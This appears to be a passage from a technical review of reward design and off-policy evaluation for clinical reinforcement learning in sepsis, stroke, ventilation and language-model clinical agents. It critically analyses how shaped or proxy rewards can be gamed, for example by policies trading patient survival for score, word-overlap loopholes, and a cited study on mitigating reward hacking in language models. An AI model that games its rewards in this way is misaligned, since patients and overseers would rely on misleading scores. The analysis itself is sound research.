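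Where the doctors rarely gave a treatment, FQE's regression has to extrapolate. In WIS, a weight as large as 10<sup>15</sup> can reveal the lack of data, but FQE has no such weights. Like WIS, FQE also depends on the state containing everything that guided the doctors.

### Scoring the outcome by itself

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's score can mislead if the score uses the shaped reward that trained the policy. In the earlier example with treatments A and B, with a bonus of 0.3 per step in the target range, switching to B raises the score by 0.6 points, but four more patients in every hundred die. More data would only make the evaluator more confident in the 0.6-point gain.

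The remedy is to score the outcome return and the shaping return separately, which needs no extra data. With WIS, the evaluator keeps the same weights and calculates two averages, which add up exactly to the total:

$$\hat V_{\text{total}} = \hat V_{\text{outcome}} + w\,\hat V_{\text{shaping}}$$

With FQE, the evaluator fits a separate set of action values to each reward while holding the policy fixed. Switching from A to B changes the outcome part by −1.2 and the shaping part by +1.8, so B earns more shaping reward but has a worse estimated outcome. If the evaluator also sets the outcome reward to 1 for survival and 0 for death and drops the discounting, the outcome part becomes an estimated survival rate. This rate can be compared between programs trained with different bonuses, whereas total scores can't because each reward design has its own scale.

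Potential-based shaping needs the same split when the evaluator uses WIS. The shaping return is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which has the same true average under every policy, but WIS estimates that average with weights that depend on the policy. Suppose the potential is minus the SOFA score, so the shaping return is the SOFA score at admission. The patient with two high doses was admitted with a score of 14, and the other 24 with a score of 8. The plain average is 8.24, but the weighted average is 11.84, so the new policy's estimate rises by 3.6 points because its most heavily weighted patient arrived very ill. The theorem that potential-based shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged does not rule out this evaluation error.

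### How a reward carries severity into the score

Separate scores still don't guarantee a fair comparison, because the outcome depends heavily on how ill patients were to begin with. Suppose 90% of 100 milder patients and 50% of 100 sicker patients survive, whichever treatment they receive. The program's state doesn't distinguish the two groups, but doctors can, and they give intensive treatment to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the milder ones, and standard treatment to the rest. In the records, 58% of patients survive after intensive treatment and 82% after standard treatment. A policy of standard treatment for everyone therefore has an estimated survival of 82%, compared with 70% under the doctors, even though it would not save any more patients.

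Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found this kind of bias against aggressive treatment in learned sepsis policies (*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*).

A shaping reward can make this false gain larger. Suppose 30% of the sicker patients and 5% of the milder ones deteriorate early, again regardless of treatment, and the designer subtracts 0.2 for each deterioration. Early deterioration occurs in 17.5% of all patients but only 10% of those on standard treatment. If survival earns 1 point, the apparent gain grows from 0.12 to 0.135. The added 0.015 comes from the same difference in severity, so it isn't independent evidence of a benefit.

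The designer could correct for this by predicting each patient's outcome from their condition at admission and rewarding only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. In the example, this would subtract 0.9 from each milder patient's reward and 0.5 from each sicker patient's. Both treatments would then average zero, and the false gain would disappear. The correction works because the prediction uses information that the state lacks. If the state already captured severity, the program would be comparing patients of similar severity, and the subtraction would lower both policies' scores by the same amount.

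### An apparent gain in 44,894 stroke patients

Rhee tested this correction on a Korean registry of patients treated for ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) at 20 large hospitals. The main analysis covers admissions since April 2018. The program chose among six options in the acute phase and again at discharge. Most were combinations of cholesterol-lowering statins and drugs against blood clots. The main outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

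The study covers five algorithm families and 14 reward designs, though not in every combination. Rhee first compared the families under one common reward, using an earlier version of the data. CQL, BCQ and plain imitation of the doctors showed no clear difference from the doctors, and IQL did slightly worse. Decision Transformer, a sequence model, did about as well as the doctors, but FQE was not available for it. Rhee applied the severity correction only to CQL, at one setting.

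The standard reward penalised disability, subtracted 0.3 for death, added 0.1 for a very good recovery and included a small term for early changes in stroke severity. Under FQE, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty of 0.2 for marked neurological deterioration within 72 hours, and the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale changes the reward by 0.167, so the two gains equal only about 4% and 6% of a point.

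To correct the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict disability from 743 measurements taken before treatment, and rewarded only the difference between actual and predicted disability. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability, so most of what the original reward measured was predictable at admission. A similar model predicted early deterioration.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
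|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard with deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Corrected disability, no deterioration penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Corrected disability, uncorrected penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Corrected disability, corrected penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| Disability after one year | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
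| Disability after one year, corrected | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

Correcting both parts of the reward left an estimate of 0.0025, which is 1.5% of a point on the disability scale and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding* and attributes 218.6% of the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 to correcting the final reward. That percentage depends on the order of the corrections. Correcting the final reward first lowers the estimate by 0.0167, to well below zero, and correcting the penalty then raises it to 0.0025. The reported effects imply that in the opposite order, correcting the final reward would account for just under half of the fall.

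Some of the change in the three-month comparison may come from the corrected reward leaving out the separate terms for death and very good recovery. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem, since both versions use only disability in the final reward, and there the whole gain disappeared.

Subtracting a prediction made at admission can't change the true difference between two policies for the same patients. If the estimate changes anyway, either the doctors acted on information missing from the state, which included 421 of the measurements, or FQE was inaccurate. Both may be true here. Correcting the deterioration penalty alone moved the estimate from −0.0065 to +0.0025, almost as much as the largest three-month gain. Rhee's test could not distinguish that shift from chance. The p-values are also probably too small, because the 15 evaluations behind each figure share most of their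 training patients.

Rhee also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. Rhee argues that the E-value does not account for severity that enters through the reward. It is also doubtful because it was calculated from the gain divided by its standard error, so even a very small gain gets a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough. Under a different assumption about the standard error, the same gain has an E-value of 302.

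Simpler methods gave similar results. A comparison of patients with and without statins, done without reinforcement learning, gave an effect of 0.0355 before the correction and 0.0088 after. Rhee found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any of the treatments compared. Rhee estimates that the correction could also have hidden up to 27% of a real treatment effect, which would raise the 0.0033 to only about 0.0045.

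The study is one author's analysis of one registry, and the hospitals in it already followed guidelines closely, so a program had little to improve. It is also a poor test of long treatment sequences like those in sepsis, because about 98% of the measurements in the state did not change between the two decisions. The evidence against the apparent gain is still strong, mainly because of the one-year result.

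### When the metric picks the winner

Two years earlier, Luo and colleagues showed how much sepsis results depend on the choice of reward and evaluation method. They compared ten policies in 13 patient groups under nine metrics and three reward designs: survival only, the SOFA and lactate formula, and the NEWS2 version. Including repeated runs, they carried out 17,550 evaluations. The policies included four offline algorithms, a model that imitated the doctors, and naive baselines such as random doses, no drugs, and the maximum dose every time.

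Which method won most often depended on the reward. CQL did when the reward counted only survival, and a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network and no safeguards for fixed data) did under NEWS2. Under the SOFA reward, the imitation model won more often than any of the reinforcement learning programs.

On the full test set with the NEWS2 reward, the doctors' actual average return was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimated a better return for random treatment, at −3.84. A naive baseline labelled "weight" scored highest, at −3.78, although it almost never matched the doctors' choices. CQL scored −4.10. With a version of WIS that averages over resampled data, the "weight" baseline dropped to −4.73, below the doctors. Giving no drugs, alternating between treatments and following BCQ all scored exactly −4.58 under plain WIS, which suggests that the same few stays received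 nearly all the importance weight.

A third method, the doubly robust estimator, combines importance weights with estimated action values and is supposed to work if either is accurate. It scored the maximum-dose policy at −0.19, better than every other policy except the deep Q-network.

When a naive baseline outscores the doctors, Luo and colleagues take that as evidence against the metric. That is debatable for random treatment, since choosing at random among the usual treatments does as well as the doctors in ICU-Sepsis. But giving everyone maximum doses cannot plausibly be among the best treatments for sepsis, so at least the doubly robust scores must be badly wrong.

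Luo and colleagues also found that, with survival rewards of ±100 or ±15, the largest errors in the estimated action values clustered around high estimates, which suggests that the models had not learned to predict survival well. The NEWS2 reward did not show this pattern, presumably because it changes smoothly from step to step. A shaped score may therefore be easier to estimate than survival, but the more precise estimates are of the early warning score rather than survival.

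Resampling records into fixed time steps can cause an error that all these methods miss. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found that programs trained on such records adapted poorly to irregular decision times, and that standard retrospective evaluation could not detect the problem when its data was resampled the same way.

### What simulators can settle

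In a simulator, an experimenter can check a policy's score against its true value. Choudhary and colleagues published the full table of transition probabilities for ICU-Sepsis, so anyone can calculate a policy's exact value, which in this simulator is the probability that the patient survives.

This makes the simulator a good place to test guideline rewards. Choudhary and colleagues also provide the average measurements for each state, so an experimenter could add a blood pressure bonus to states in the target range, train programs with bonuses of different sizes, and find the size at which survival starts to fall. The experimenter could then generate artificial records under the doctors' policy and check whether WIS and FQE detect the fall.

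The answer would hold for the simulator but not necessarily for patients. The simulator's transition probabilities come from hospital records, so if its 716 states leave out part of what made doctors choose a treatment, it reproduces the resulting bias as if it were a treatment effect. ICU-Sepsis also assigns any treatment with 20 or fewer recorded uses in a state the average effect of the permitted treatments there, so a program that chooses an extreme dose to meet a blood pressure target would not encounter the real danger of that dose.

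*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a simulator that runs in continuous time and lets a policy decide when to treat as well as how, so it is suited to testing the effect of irregular decision times. For sepsis, it models six bodily measurements and three treatments, using simplified physiological equations and a neural network fitted to MIMIC-III. The reward combines a smoothed approximation of SOFA with a penalty for vasopressor use, and safety is measured separately by lactate.

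An experimenter can see in MedGym whether a better SOFA-based return comes with worse lactate. MedGym's sepsis reward does not include survival, so it cannot show whether the better return comes with more deaths. The designers also fitted each patient's model to that patient's record alone, so the predicted response to a treatment the patient never received depends on the assumed equations and the network's extrapolation.

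## What intensive-care studies found

The most direct test of a guideline reward comes from mechanical ventilation. Den Hengst, Otten and colleagues added such a reward to a program that chooses ventilator settings and found that it had no positive effect (*Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care*, 2024). Den Hengst's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Behave* (2023), gives the details, but its explanation of the worst result does not fit its own formula.

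### A ventilation guideline at seven sizes

Every four hours the program chooses the volume of each breath, the share of oxygen in the inhaled air, and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths (positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP). It learned from 10,581 periods of ventilation in MIMIC-III, each covering at most the four hours before ventilation began and the 72 hours after. Each setting has seven levels, which gives 343 possible actions in each of 650 typical states. Survival at 90 days adds 100 points. In the earlier ventilation program that den Hengst extended, death subtracts 100.

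The guideline is a lung-protective strategy from a trial in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. In that trial, smaller breaths reduced deaths. Den Hengst and his clinical colleagues split the guideline in two. Rules about the settings became a filter that permits only 72 of the 343 actions. Rules about the patient's condition became a reward, since no filter can forbid a patient to have acidic blood. There are four of these:

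- a plateau pressure (the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in) of at most 30 cm of water
- a blood pH between 7.2 and 7.5
- at most 35 breaths a minute
- an oxygen saturation of at least 88%

The potential of a state is the share of these rules that the patient meets, multiplied by a constant $c$:

$$\Phi(s) = c \times \frac{\text{rules met}}{4}$$

The potential $\Phi$ is zero in final states, and the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. As defined, this is potential-based shaping with correct discounting and correct treatment of final states, which is rare among clinical rewards. Den Hengst trained programs with $c$ set to 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

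Shaping generally lowered the estimated returns, which fell sharply at $c = 6$. Den Hengst found the same pattern with other learning algorithms and with or without the filter. His explanation is that a patient who meets all the rules for 20 steps collects 6 × 20 = 120 points, more than the 100 points for survival.

That sum would be right if the bonus were 6 at every step. With the formula in the thesis, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which lies between −6 and 0, so the program gains nothing by sacrificing survival at $c = 6$ or even at $c = 600$.

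The returns may have fallen because the evaluation counted the shaping reward as well as survival, but that would hardly explain a sharp fall. Patients in the data met 97.8% of the rules on average, so every policy's score would drop by about $0.978c$ before any treatment decision. This drop grows linearly with $c$, so raising $c$ from 4 to 6 would lower the score by only about two points.

Treatments with no records are another candidate. The program had to evaluate 222,950 combinations of state and action but had about 99,000 recorded decisions to learn from, so more than half of the combinations never occurred in its training data. If the values of those combinations stayed at zero, shaping could push the values of recorded treatments below them, as in the earlier example. At $c = 6$, however, this affects only states in which the best recorded treatment is worth between 0 and 6 points,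 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the damage should be limited.

The third possibility is that the code added the bonus at every step without later subtracting it, as the sum of 120 implies. Since nearly all patients met nearly all the rules, such a bonus would mostly reward time on the ventilator. At $c = 6$, three extra steps would add 17.6 points, as much as a rise of nine percentage points in survival. That could produce a sharp fall, but it would also mean the experiment tested a different reward from the one in the thesis. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

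The high rate of compliance also limits what the experiment could show. Den Hengst suggests that the records were already rich enough without the extra reward, or that the reward does not help a program reduce deaths. A simpler explanation is that the reward contained very little information because it rated almost all patients the same. A guideline that doctors often fail to meet would be a better test.

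FQE supplied all the scores at the different values of $c$. The programs in this comparison always chose the highest-valued treatment, and their effective sample size was close to zero, so WIS could use almost no recorded stays. The filter brought compliance with the rules on settings to 100% and lowered FQE's estimate of return only slightly. The guideline thus had more effect as a restriction on treatments than as a reward, though the filter guarantees full compliance by construction.

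### Six weights for patients with covid

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) varied the weight of the step rewards over a much wider range in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They used 1,118 intensive-care admissions of covid patients from a Dutch database. Their programs set PEEP and the share of oxygen every hour, so the average admission of 12.8 days had about 307 steps.

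The study's appendix, *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, gives the reward in full. The step rewards depend mainly on the P/F ratio, which compares the oxygen pressure in the patient's blood with the share of oxygen in the inhaled air. A ratio above 300 earns 3 points an hour. A ventilated patient whose ratio is stable between 150 and 300 earns 1 point, and a stable ratio below 150 costs 1 point. Larger changes in the ratio bring a point or cost one, and further terms concern dead space, the part of each breath that does not remove carbon dioxide. (As printed, the formula penalises a rise in the P/F ratio and rewards a rise in dead space. Both signs make sense if "change" means the old value minus the new one.)

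At the end of the stay, the agent loses between 100 and 300 points if the patient died in intensive care, depending on when the death occurred. If the patient survived, the agent gains up to 150 points for a quick discharge from intensive care and up to 150 more if the patient went home. Roggeveen and colleagues multiplied the step rewards by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 and did not change the final rewards.

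The step rewards are large at all of these weights. At a weight of 1, ignoring discounting and the dead-space terms, a ventilated patient with a stable ratio of 200 earns 307 points over an average stay, slightly more than the 300 for the best possible outcome. At a weight of 8, a single stable day earns 192 points, more than the 150 for going home.

The penalties can make an early death score higher than survival. For a very ill patient whose ratio stays below 150, surviving two weeks and then going home gives a total of $200 - 336w$, where $w$ is the weight, while dying after 72 hours gives $-300 - 72w$. The death scores higher when $w$ is above about 1.9, as it is for three of the six weights in the study. If the appendix's separate penalty for death in hospital also applies, the threshold rises to about 3, which two of the weights still exceed. The example is somewhat extreme, because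 real patients would not stay below 150 until the hour they went home, but nothing in the formula prevents this result.

Roggeveen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained with one weight would still score well with the other five, but did not look for such reversals. They trained 69,120 neural networks and derived two policies from each, one that always took the action with the highest value and one that could move each setting by only one level at a time. Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well in the first evaluation. Only 9,635 of those, or 56%, also passed when the researchers rescored them with the other weights.

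So for 44% of the apparently good policies, looking good depended on the choice of weight. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the policies that failed may have been overfitted or may not generalise. But a policy that scores well when gas exchange counts heavily and badly when it counts little may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. In that case, failing the test is a useful sign of a conflict between the two kinds of reward.

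Passing is weaker evidence, partly because all six weights include the step rewards. A policy can pass by doing well on gas exchange without improving survival, and the series has no weight of zero to rule this out. All the weights were also applied to the same test patients, about 335 of them. With 138,240 policies to choose from, some will suit those patients by luck, and much of that luck carries over from one weight to the next. The researchers found an odd bias against one combination of pressure and oxygen in a network whose policies had passed every test and ranked in the top tenth. They thought this could rule the network out for clinical use.

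Roggeveen and colleagues did not test whether small changes in a reward can transform a policy, though their paper is sometimes cited for that claim. Each weight in their experiment is twice the one before, and the largest is 32 times the smallest. The claim appears in their introduction, but it comes from a 2020 sensitivity analysis in which Lu, Shahn and colleagues studied a sepsis program with the same type of network.

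### The case against a large outcome reward

The problem so far has been shaping rewards that are too large, but Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue in *MEDR* that designers often make the opposite mistake, giving the outcome so much weight that it obscures useful intermediate signals. They also think survival is a poor training signal. A robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so a program that learns from outcomes can credit or blame treatments for results they didn't cause.

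This argument has some merit. In the earlier example, with 100 patients on each treatment and outcome rewards of ±15, the standard error was about 1.8 points, so the program would have a fair chance of detecting a one-point advantage on a sensible step reward. With outcome rewards of ±100, the standard error is about 12 points, and the program is unlikely to detect the same advantage.

Xu and colleagues also borrowed an argument from research on motivation in learning systems. When a learner has limited data or ability, the best reward to train it on may not be the measure its designer uses to judge success. They therefore removed mortality from the reward and used it only to choose between candidate rewards.

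Their method, medR, relies on a language model to write the reward. The model first receives statistics on every measurement in the records, such as how often it is missing and how closely it follows mortality, and picks the most important ones. The researchers repeat this several times, keep the measurements with enough votes, and check them with clinicians. The model then writes several candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has the form

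$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ scores how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values. Older measurements count for less, and the whole score decays with time since the start of the record. The last term penalizes treatment, and the penalty increases with the dose.

Xu and colleagues add up each candidate reward over recorded stays and correlate the totals with three measures: a mix of survival and stable SOFA scores, how fresh the measurements were, and improvement per unit of treatment. They choose the candidate with the best balance of the three correlations. The printed formula for the first correlation gives credit for each step at which the SOFA score stays close to its starting value, so a patient whose organs recover quickly loses credit. This may be a slip in the notation, because the accompanying text mentions only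 increases in SOFA.

The researchers tested medR on three tasks, all in hourly steps:

- fluids and vasopressors for 7,501 patients with sepsis
- ventilator settings for 2,168 patients with respiratory failure
- the dose of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, for 857 patients

The researchers trained with BCQ on the first two tasks and with IQL on the third, where the dose can take any value in a range.

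### What the medR reward adds up to

The potential terms cancel in the usual way. Over a record of $N$ steps, the discounted sum is

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N,N) - \Phi(s_0,0) - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,C(a_t)$$

Ordinary potential-based shaping would add this sum to an outcome reward, which would determine the best policy. Here there is no outcome reward, so the program's only goal is to maximize the sum. If the designers had set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, only the penalty for treatment would remain, and the best policy would be to give no treatment. A leftover final potential is a flaw in most designs, but in this one it is the only part of the reward that favors keeping the patient well. Xu and colleagues state that they keep the form of potential-based shaping without its guarantee because they do not accept mortality as the definition of ideal treatment.

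What matters, then, is how much the final state is worth compared with the cost of getting there. Xu and colleagues print a sample of the generated code for sepsis. Its potential halves every 48 hours, and the discount factor in the template is 0.99 per hour. Their sepsis records run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after. If the potential of a perfectly healthy patient is 1, then at the end of those 72 hours it contributes

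$$0.99^{72} \times 0.5^{72/48} \approx 0.17$$

If the drug penalty enters at full weight, as in the template, the lowest dose of one drug lowers the reward by 0.0625 an hour, or about 0.19 over three hours. A program that followed this reward exactly would not give that dose for three hours even if it made the difference between the worst possible final state and perfect health.

The trained program does not behave like this, presumably because BCQ keeps it close to what doctors did. Xu and colleagues report that medR's policies used lower doses than policies trained on hand-written rewards. They count this as an advantage, but the formula would push doses down whether or not patients needed them.

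The decay also creates a problem with deaths, because it rewards a record that ends early, whatever the reason. Xu and colleagues intend it to prevent needlessly long stays, and they write that it forces the program to stabilise patients early. It does not, because the total is the same whenever a patient recovers during a stay of a given length. Suppose two patients start with a health score of 0.3 and end with 0.9 after 48 hours, one having recovered in the first hour and the other in the last. With equal treatment costs, both have a total of −0.02, because the scores in between cancel.

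A dying patient might have a SOFA score of 15, a lactate of 10 mmol/L, a base excess of −12 (a sign of severe acid build-up), a mean arterial pressure of 55 mm Hg, a heart rate of 110 and no urine output. If all six measurements are fresh and equally weighted, the sample code gives this patient a health score of about 0.36. Much of that comes from the urine term, which scores 0.94 out of 1. The code scales urine output over a range from −3,000 to 4,400 mL, so zero output is only slightly below the threshold of 40 mL.

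The final potential is worth 0.20 if this patient dies after 24 hours and 0.17 if the patient instead recovers completely by 72 hours. The death therefore scores higher, even before the penalty for two more days of treatment. A large enough outcome reward would correct this, but medR has none. These figures come from one sample of the code, and other candidates may decay more slowly, but any decaying potential without an outcome reward has the same weakness to some degree.

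### How medR scored

Xu and colleagues compared medR with three kinds of hand-written reward. The outcome-only reward gives 100 points for leaving intensive care alive and −100 for dying there. The process-only reward depends on measurements taken during the stay, and the combined reward includes both. The table gives the WIS estimates, where higher is better.

| Training reward | Sepsis | Ventilation | Renal replacement |
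|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own treatment) | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Outcome only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Process only | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Combined | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR, reward written by GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

Policies trained on outcome rewards scored poorly, especially in sepsis, but the scores do not measure survival. To compare all the policies on one scale, the researchers scored them with a separate reward generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A policy trained only on survival was not trained on that reward, so a low score does not show whether more or fewer of its patients would die. The study did not estimate mortality under any of the policies.

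The headline figures have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues report scores 77.3%, 66.7% and 60.3% higher than the clinicians' on the three tasks, but these percentages depend on where the scale's zero is set. Subtracting 100 points from every sepsis score would reduce the 77% improvement to 27% without changing the ranking or the gaps between scores.

Some of the gaps are also within the margin of error. In sepsis, the 95% intervals for medR and the process-only reward overlap slightly. On renal replacement, the intervals for all the trained policies overlap heavily. The medR interval runs from −52.70 to −16.53, and the outcome-only interval from −51.31 to −17.35. When a smaller language model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote the medR reward, medR scored −39.49 on this task. That is below all three kinds of hand-written reward, but again well within the margin of error. Only on ventilation is medR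 clearly ahead of all three kinds of hand-written reward.

The table does not clearly support the claim that a large outcome reward outweighs the rest. If the claim were true, adding the outcome to a process reward should make the score worse. In sepsis, the combined reward did score worse than the process-only reward (−17.73 against −13.12), but the researchers took the two rewards from different earlier studies, so the step rewards differ as well. For ventilation and renal replacement, they used the same step reward with and without the outcome. The scores were −24.30 with it and −24.97 without it for ventilation, and −35.57 and −38.97 for renal replacement. The combined reward scored higher in both cases, though the intervals overlap. The outcome reward therefore did no visible harm in these two comparisons, even on a scale that probably favours process rewards.

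Xu and colleagues also measured how often each policy agreed with the doctors who treated the survivors. For sepsis, agreement was 25.4% for the outcome-only policy and between 27.5% and 27.7% for the process-only, combined and GPT-4 medR policies. For ventilation, it ranged from 19.8% for outcome-only to 24.2% for medR. Xu and colleagues interpreted the lower figures as a failure to learn from outcomes. But many survivors would also have survived under other treatments, so agreement with their doctors is at best a rough sign of safety, and a difference of two percentage points is weak evidence.

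In the ablation, Xu and colleagues removed one component of medR at a time. Without the potential, the first correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.44 in sepsis and from 0.69 to 0.41 in ventilation. They call this a catastrophic collapse in performance, but the figures describe rewards added up over recorded stays, not the policies that result from training on them. They also used these correlations to select the medR reward, so the comparison favored it.

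Unsurprisingly, the full reward correlates with survival. Apart from the penalty for treatment, its sum depends on how a patient's last state compares with the first, and patients who are about to die generally look ill. A reward can correlate strongly with survival even if it ranks treatments wrongly, as with the combined reward that Tan and colleagues compared with mortality.

### Which studies changed only the scale

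Den Hengst's experiment is the best controlled of these, since only $c$ changed between runs. The most similar is DeepEN, the tube-feeding program that did best when the median shaping return was a fifth of the outcome reward. Den Hengst adds up the bonus over 20 steps, and by that count a fifth corresponds to $c = 1$, where he found no benefit. But if the potentials cancel as they should, even $c = 6$ amounts to only 6% of the reward for survival. The two results are therefore hard to compare until it is clear what bonus his code actually gave. They also concern different treatments, and there was little left for the ventilation guideline to improve.

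Roggeveen and colleagues' design also isolated the scale, because they trained the same set of networks at each of the six weights. But the 56% pass rate pools all the weights. It shows that policies often depend on the weight, but not which weight saves more patients.

Most other comparisons change several things at once. medR differs from the alternatives in its measurements, its formula, its penalty for treatment and whether it includes an outcome reward. Tan and colleagues compared a reward learned from clinical notes with rewards based on mortality, organ failure and NEWS2, so the content of the reward changed along with its size. Such comparisons can show that one complete design scores better than another, but not how large a guideline reward can safely be.

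In a small simulator experiment, a student project at Stanford directly changed the ratio of the outcome reward to the shaping rewards. Cutting the outcome reward from 10,000 to 1,000 while leaving the shaping rewards unchanged raised mortality under the project's offline learner. One would expect this, since the cut makes shaping count ten times as much relative to the outcome. But mortality rose under all four variants of the original setup that the project tried, so the original settings may simply have suited the learner best. With an algorithm such as CQL, shrinking the largest reward would also make the program more cautious, so the experiment would not isolate the effect of the ratio.

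## Guideline rewards for language-model clinical agents

The policy can also be a language model that reasons through a medical question, asks about a patient's findings before making a recommendation, or chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors. The outcome reward then depends on a correct answer or a simulated patient's survival, and a guideline reward scores the steps in between. Unlike policies trained on fixed records, these agents generate new attempts throughout training, so the rewards also influence what they try next.

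### One reward per attempt

Many of these agents learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same case, and each attempt $i$ receives one total reward $R_i$. GRPO compares that total with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely, and the text of the others less likely.

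Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect, because the group's mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold. The ratio of guideline reward to outcome reward stays the same, so a large guideline reward can still reverse the ranking of two policies. But that ratio only matters if the outcome varies within the group. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and following the guideline adds 0.05. If two of four attempts are correct and all four follow the guideline, the correct ones get $A = 1$ and the wrong ones get −1. If all four are correct and only two follow the guideline, those two get 1 and the others get −1. In the second case, a bonus of 0.05, or even 0.01, has as much influence as a correct answer has in the first.

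Such groups are common when bad outcomes are rare. If a simulated patient has a 10% risk of death, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no deaths. GRPO can therefore give a guideline reward more influence than its weight suggests. The earlier limit on lost survival assumes that the program maximises its average total reward, so it doesn't strictly apply here.

Correct potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO when each attempt gets a single total reward. All attempts in a group start from the same case, so the shaping adds the same amount to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A step reward can therefore affect training in this setup only if it is not potential-based.

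### Following the path without reaching the answer

In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions, mostly about cancer treatment. Many questions come with an annotated path through a guideline, which is a short list of the conditions and decisions that lead to the recommendation. The table compares several ways of training the same model. Another language model judged how closely the trained model's reasoning followed the annotated path.

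| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating answers, then GRPO on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitating answers and paths, then GRPO on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER (joint training) | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Rewarding the path barely changed adherence, which rose from 71.3 to 71.6. Accuracy had already fallen to 64.0 after the model learned to imitate the paths, so the guideline reward did not cause that loss. GRPO recovered about four points, but accuracy stayed well below the 80.1 reached by training on answers alone.

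Bhatt and Zitnik suggest that several paths may be valid for one patient, while the reward counted only one as correct. This fits better than their other explanation, that a reward cannot reinforce good paths the model never produces. That is true in general, but this model had already learned to imitate annotated paths before GRPO began.

The remaining problem, called the *path–answer gap*, is that a model can follow a correct path and still choose the wrong answer. One question describes a 72-year-old woman in poor general condition whose small-cell lung cancer has come back after chemotherapy. The model's path correctly lists the relapse and her poor condition, but three of the seven answer options fit that path: supportive care alone, supportive care with possible single-drug chemotherapy or radiotherapy, and supportive care with a wider choice of treatments. The model chose the second,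 the only one that counts as correct, but a model could follow the same path and choose either of the others.

In GUIDER, the same network has two roles. As a controller, it learns to reproduce the annotated paths and proposes four candidate paths for each case. As the policy, it writes its own path and then an answer. The path earns a score $P$ for resembling the candidates, and candidates that cover more of the annotated path count for more. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the path:

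$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] \times (1 + 0.2\,P)$$

This condition ensures that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, but a less accurate policy can still have a higher average score. If $P$ can reach 1, a policy with 70% accuracy and perfect paths averages 0.84, while a policy with 80% accuracy and no path credit averages 0.80. The condition does limit this effect, because the path bonus can offset the loss of at most a sixth of the correct answers.

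Joint training gave the best results on both measures, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from withholding path credit for wrong answers, because Bhatt and Zitnik did not test GUIDER without that rule. Accuracy rose from 77.1 with one candidate path, which was below the result for answers alone, to 80.3 with two and 82.5 with four. Allowing for several valid paths therefore seems to matter a great deal.

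The path score also has a loophole. It measures word overlap between two paths, ignoring word order and dropping words of one or two letters. "No metastases" and "metastases" therefore count as identical, although they can require opposite treatments.

A simpler kind of step reward checks only the form of the reasoning. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) gave small language models 1 point for a correct answer to a medical exam question. They subtracted up to 0.5 if the reasoning merely stated the answer, and added a penalty weighted at 0.3 if the model wrote too much before its reasoning section. They used REINFORCE, an older method that does not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the penalties kept their intended size relative to a correct answer.

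The penalties had mixed results. One model's format violations fell from 23% of answers to 5%, and its accuracy rose from 34% to 40%. The other model improved slightly on similar questions, but on a different exam its accuracy fell from 20% to 15% and its violations rose from 32% to 36%. Each test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same kind of detector that set the penalties, so the count would miss any new kind of violation that the detector does not recognise.

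### Paying an agent to ask questions

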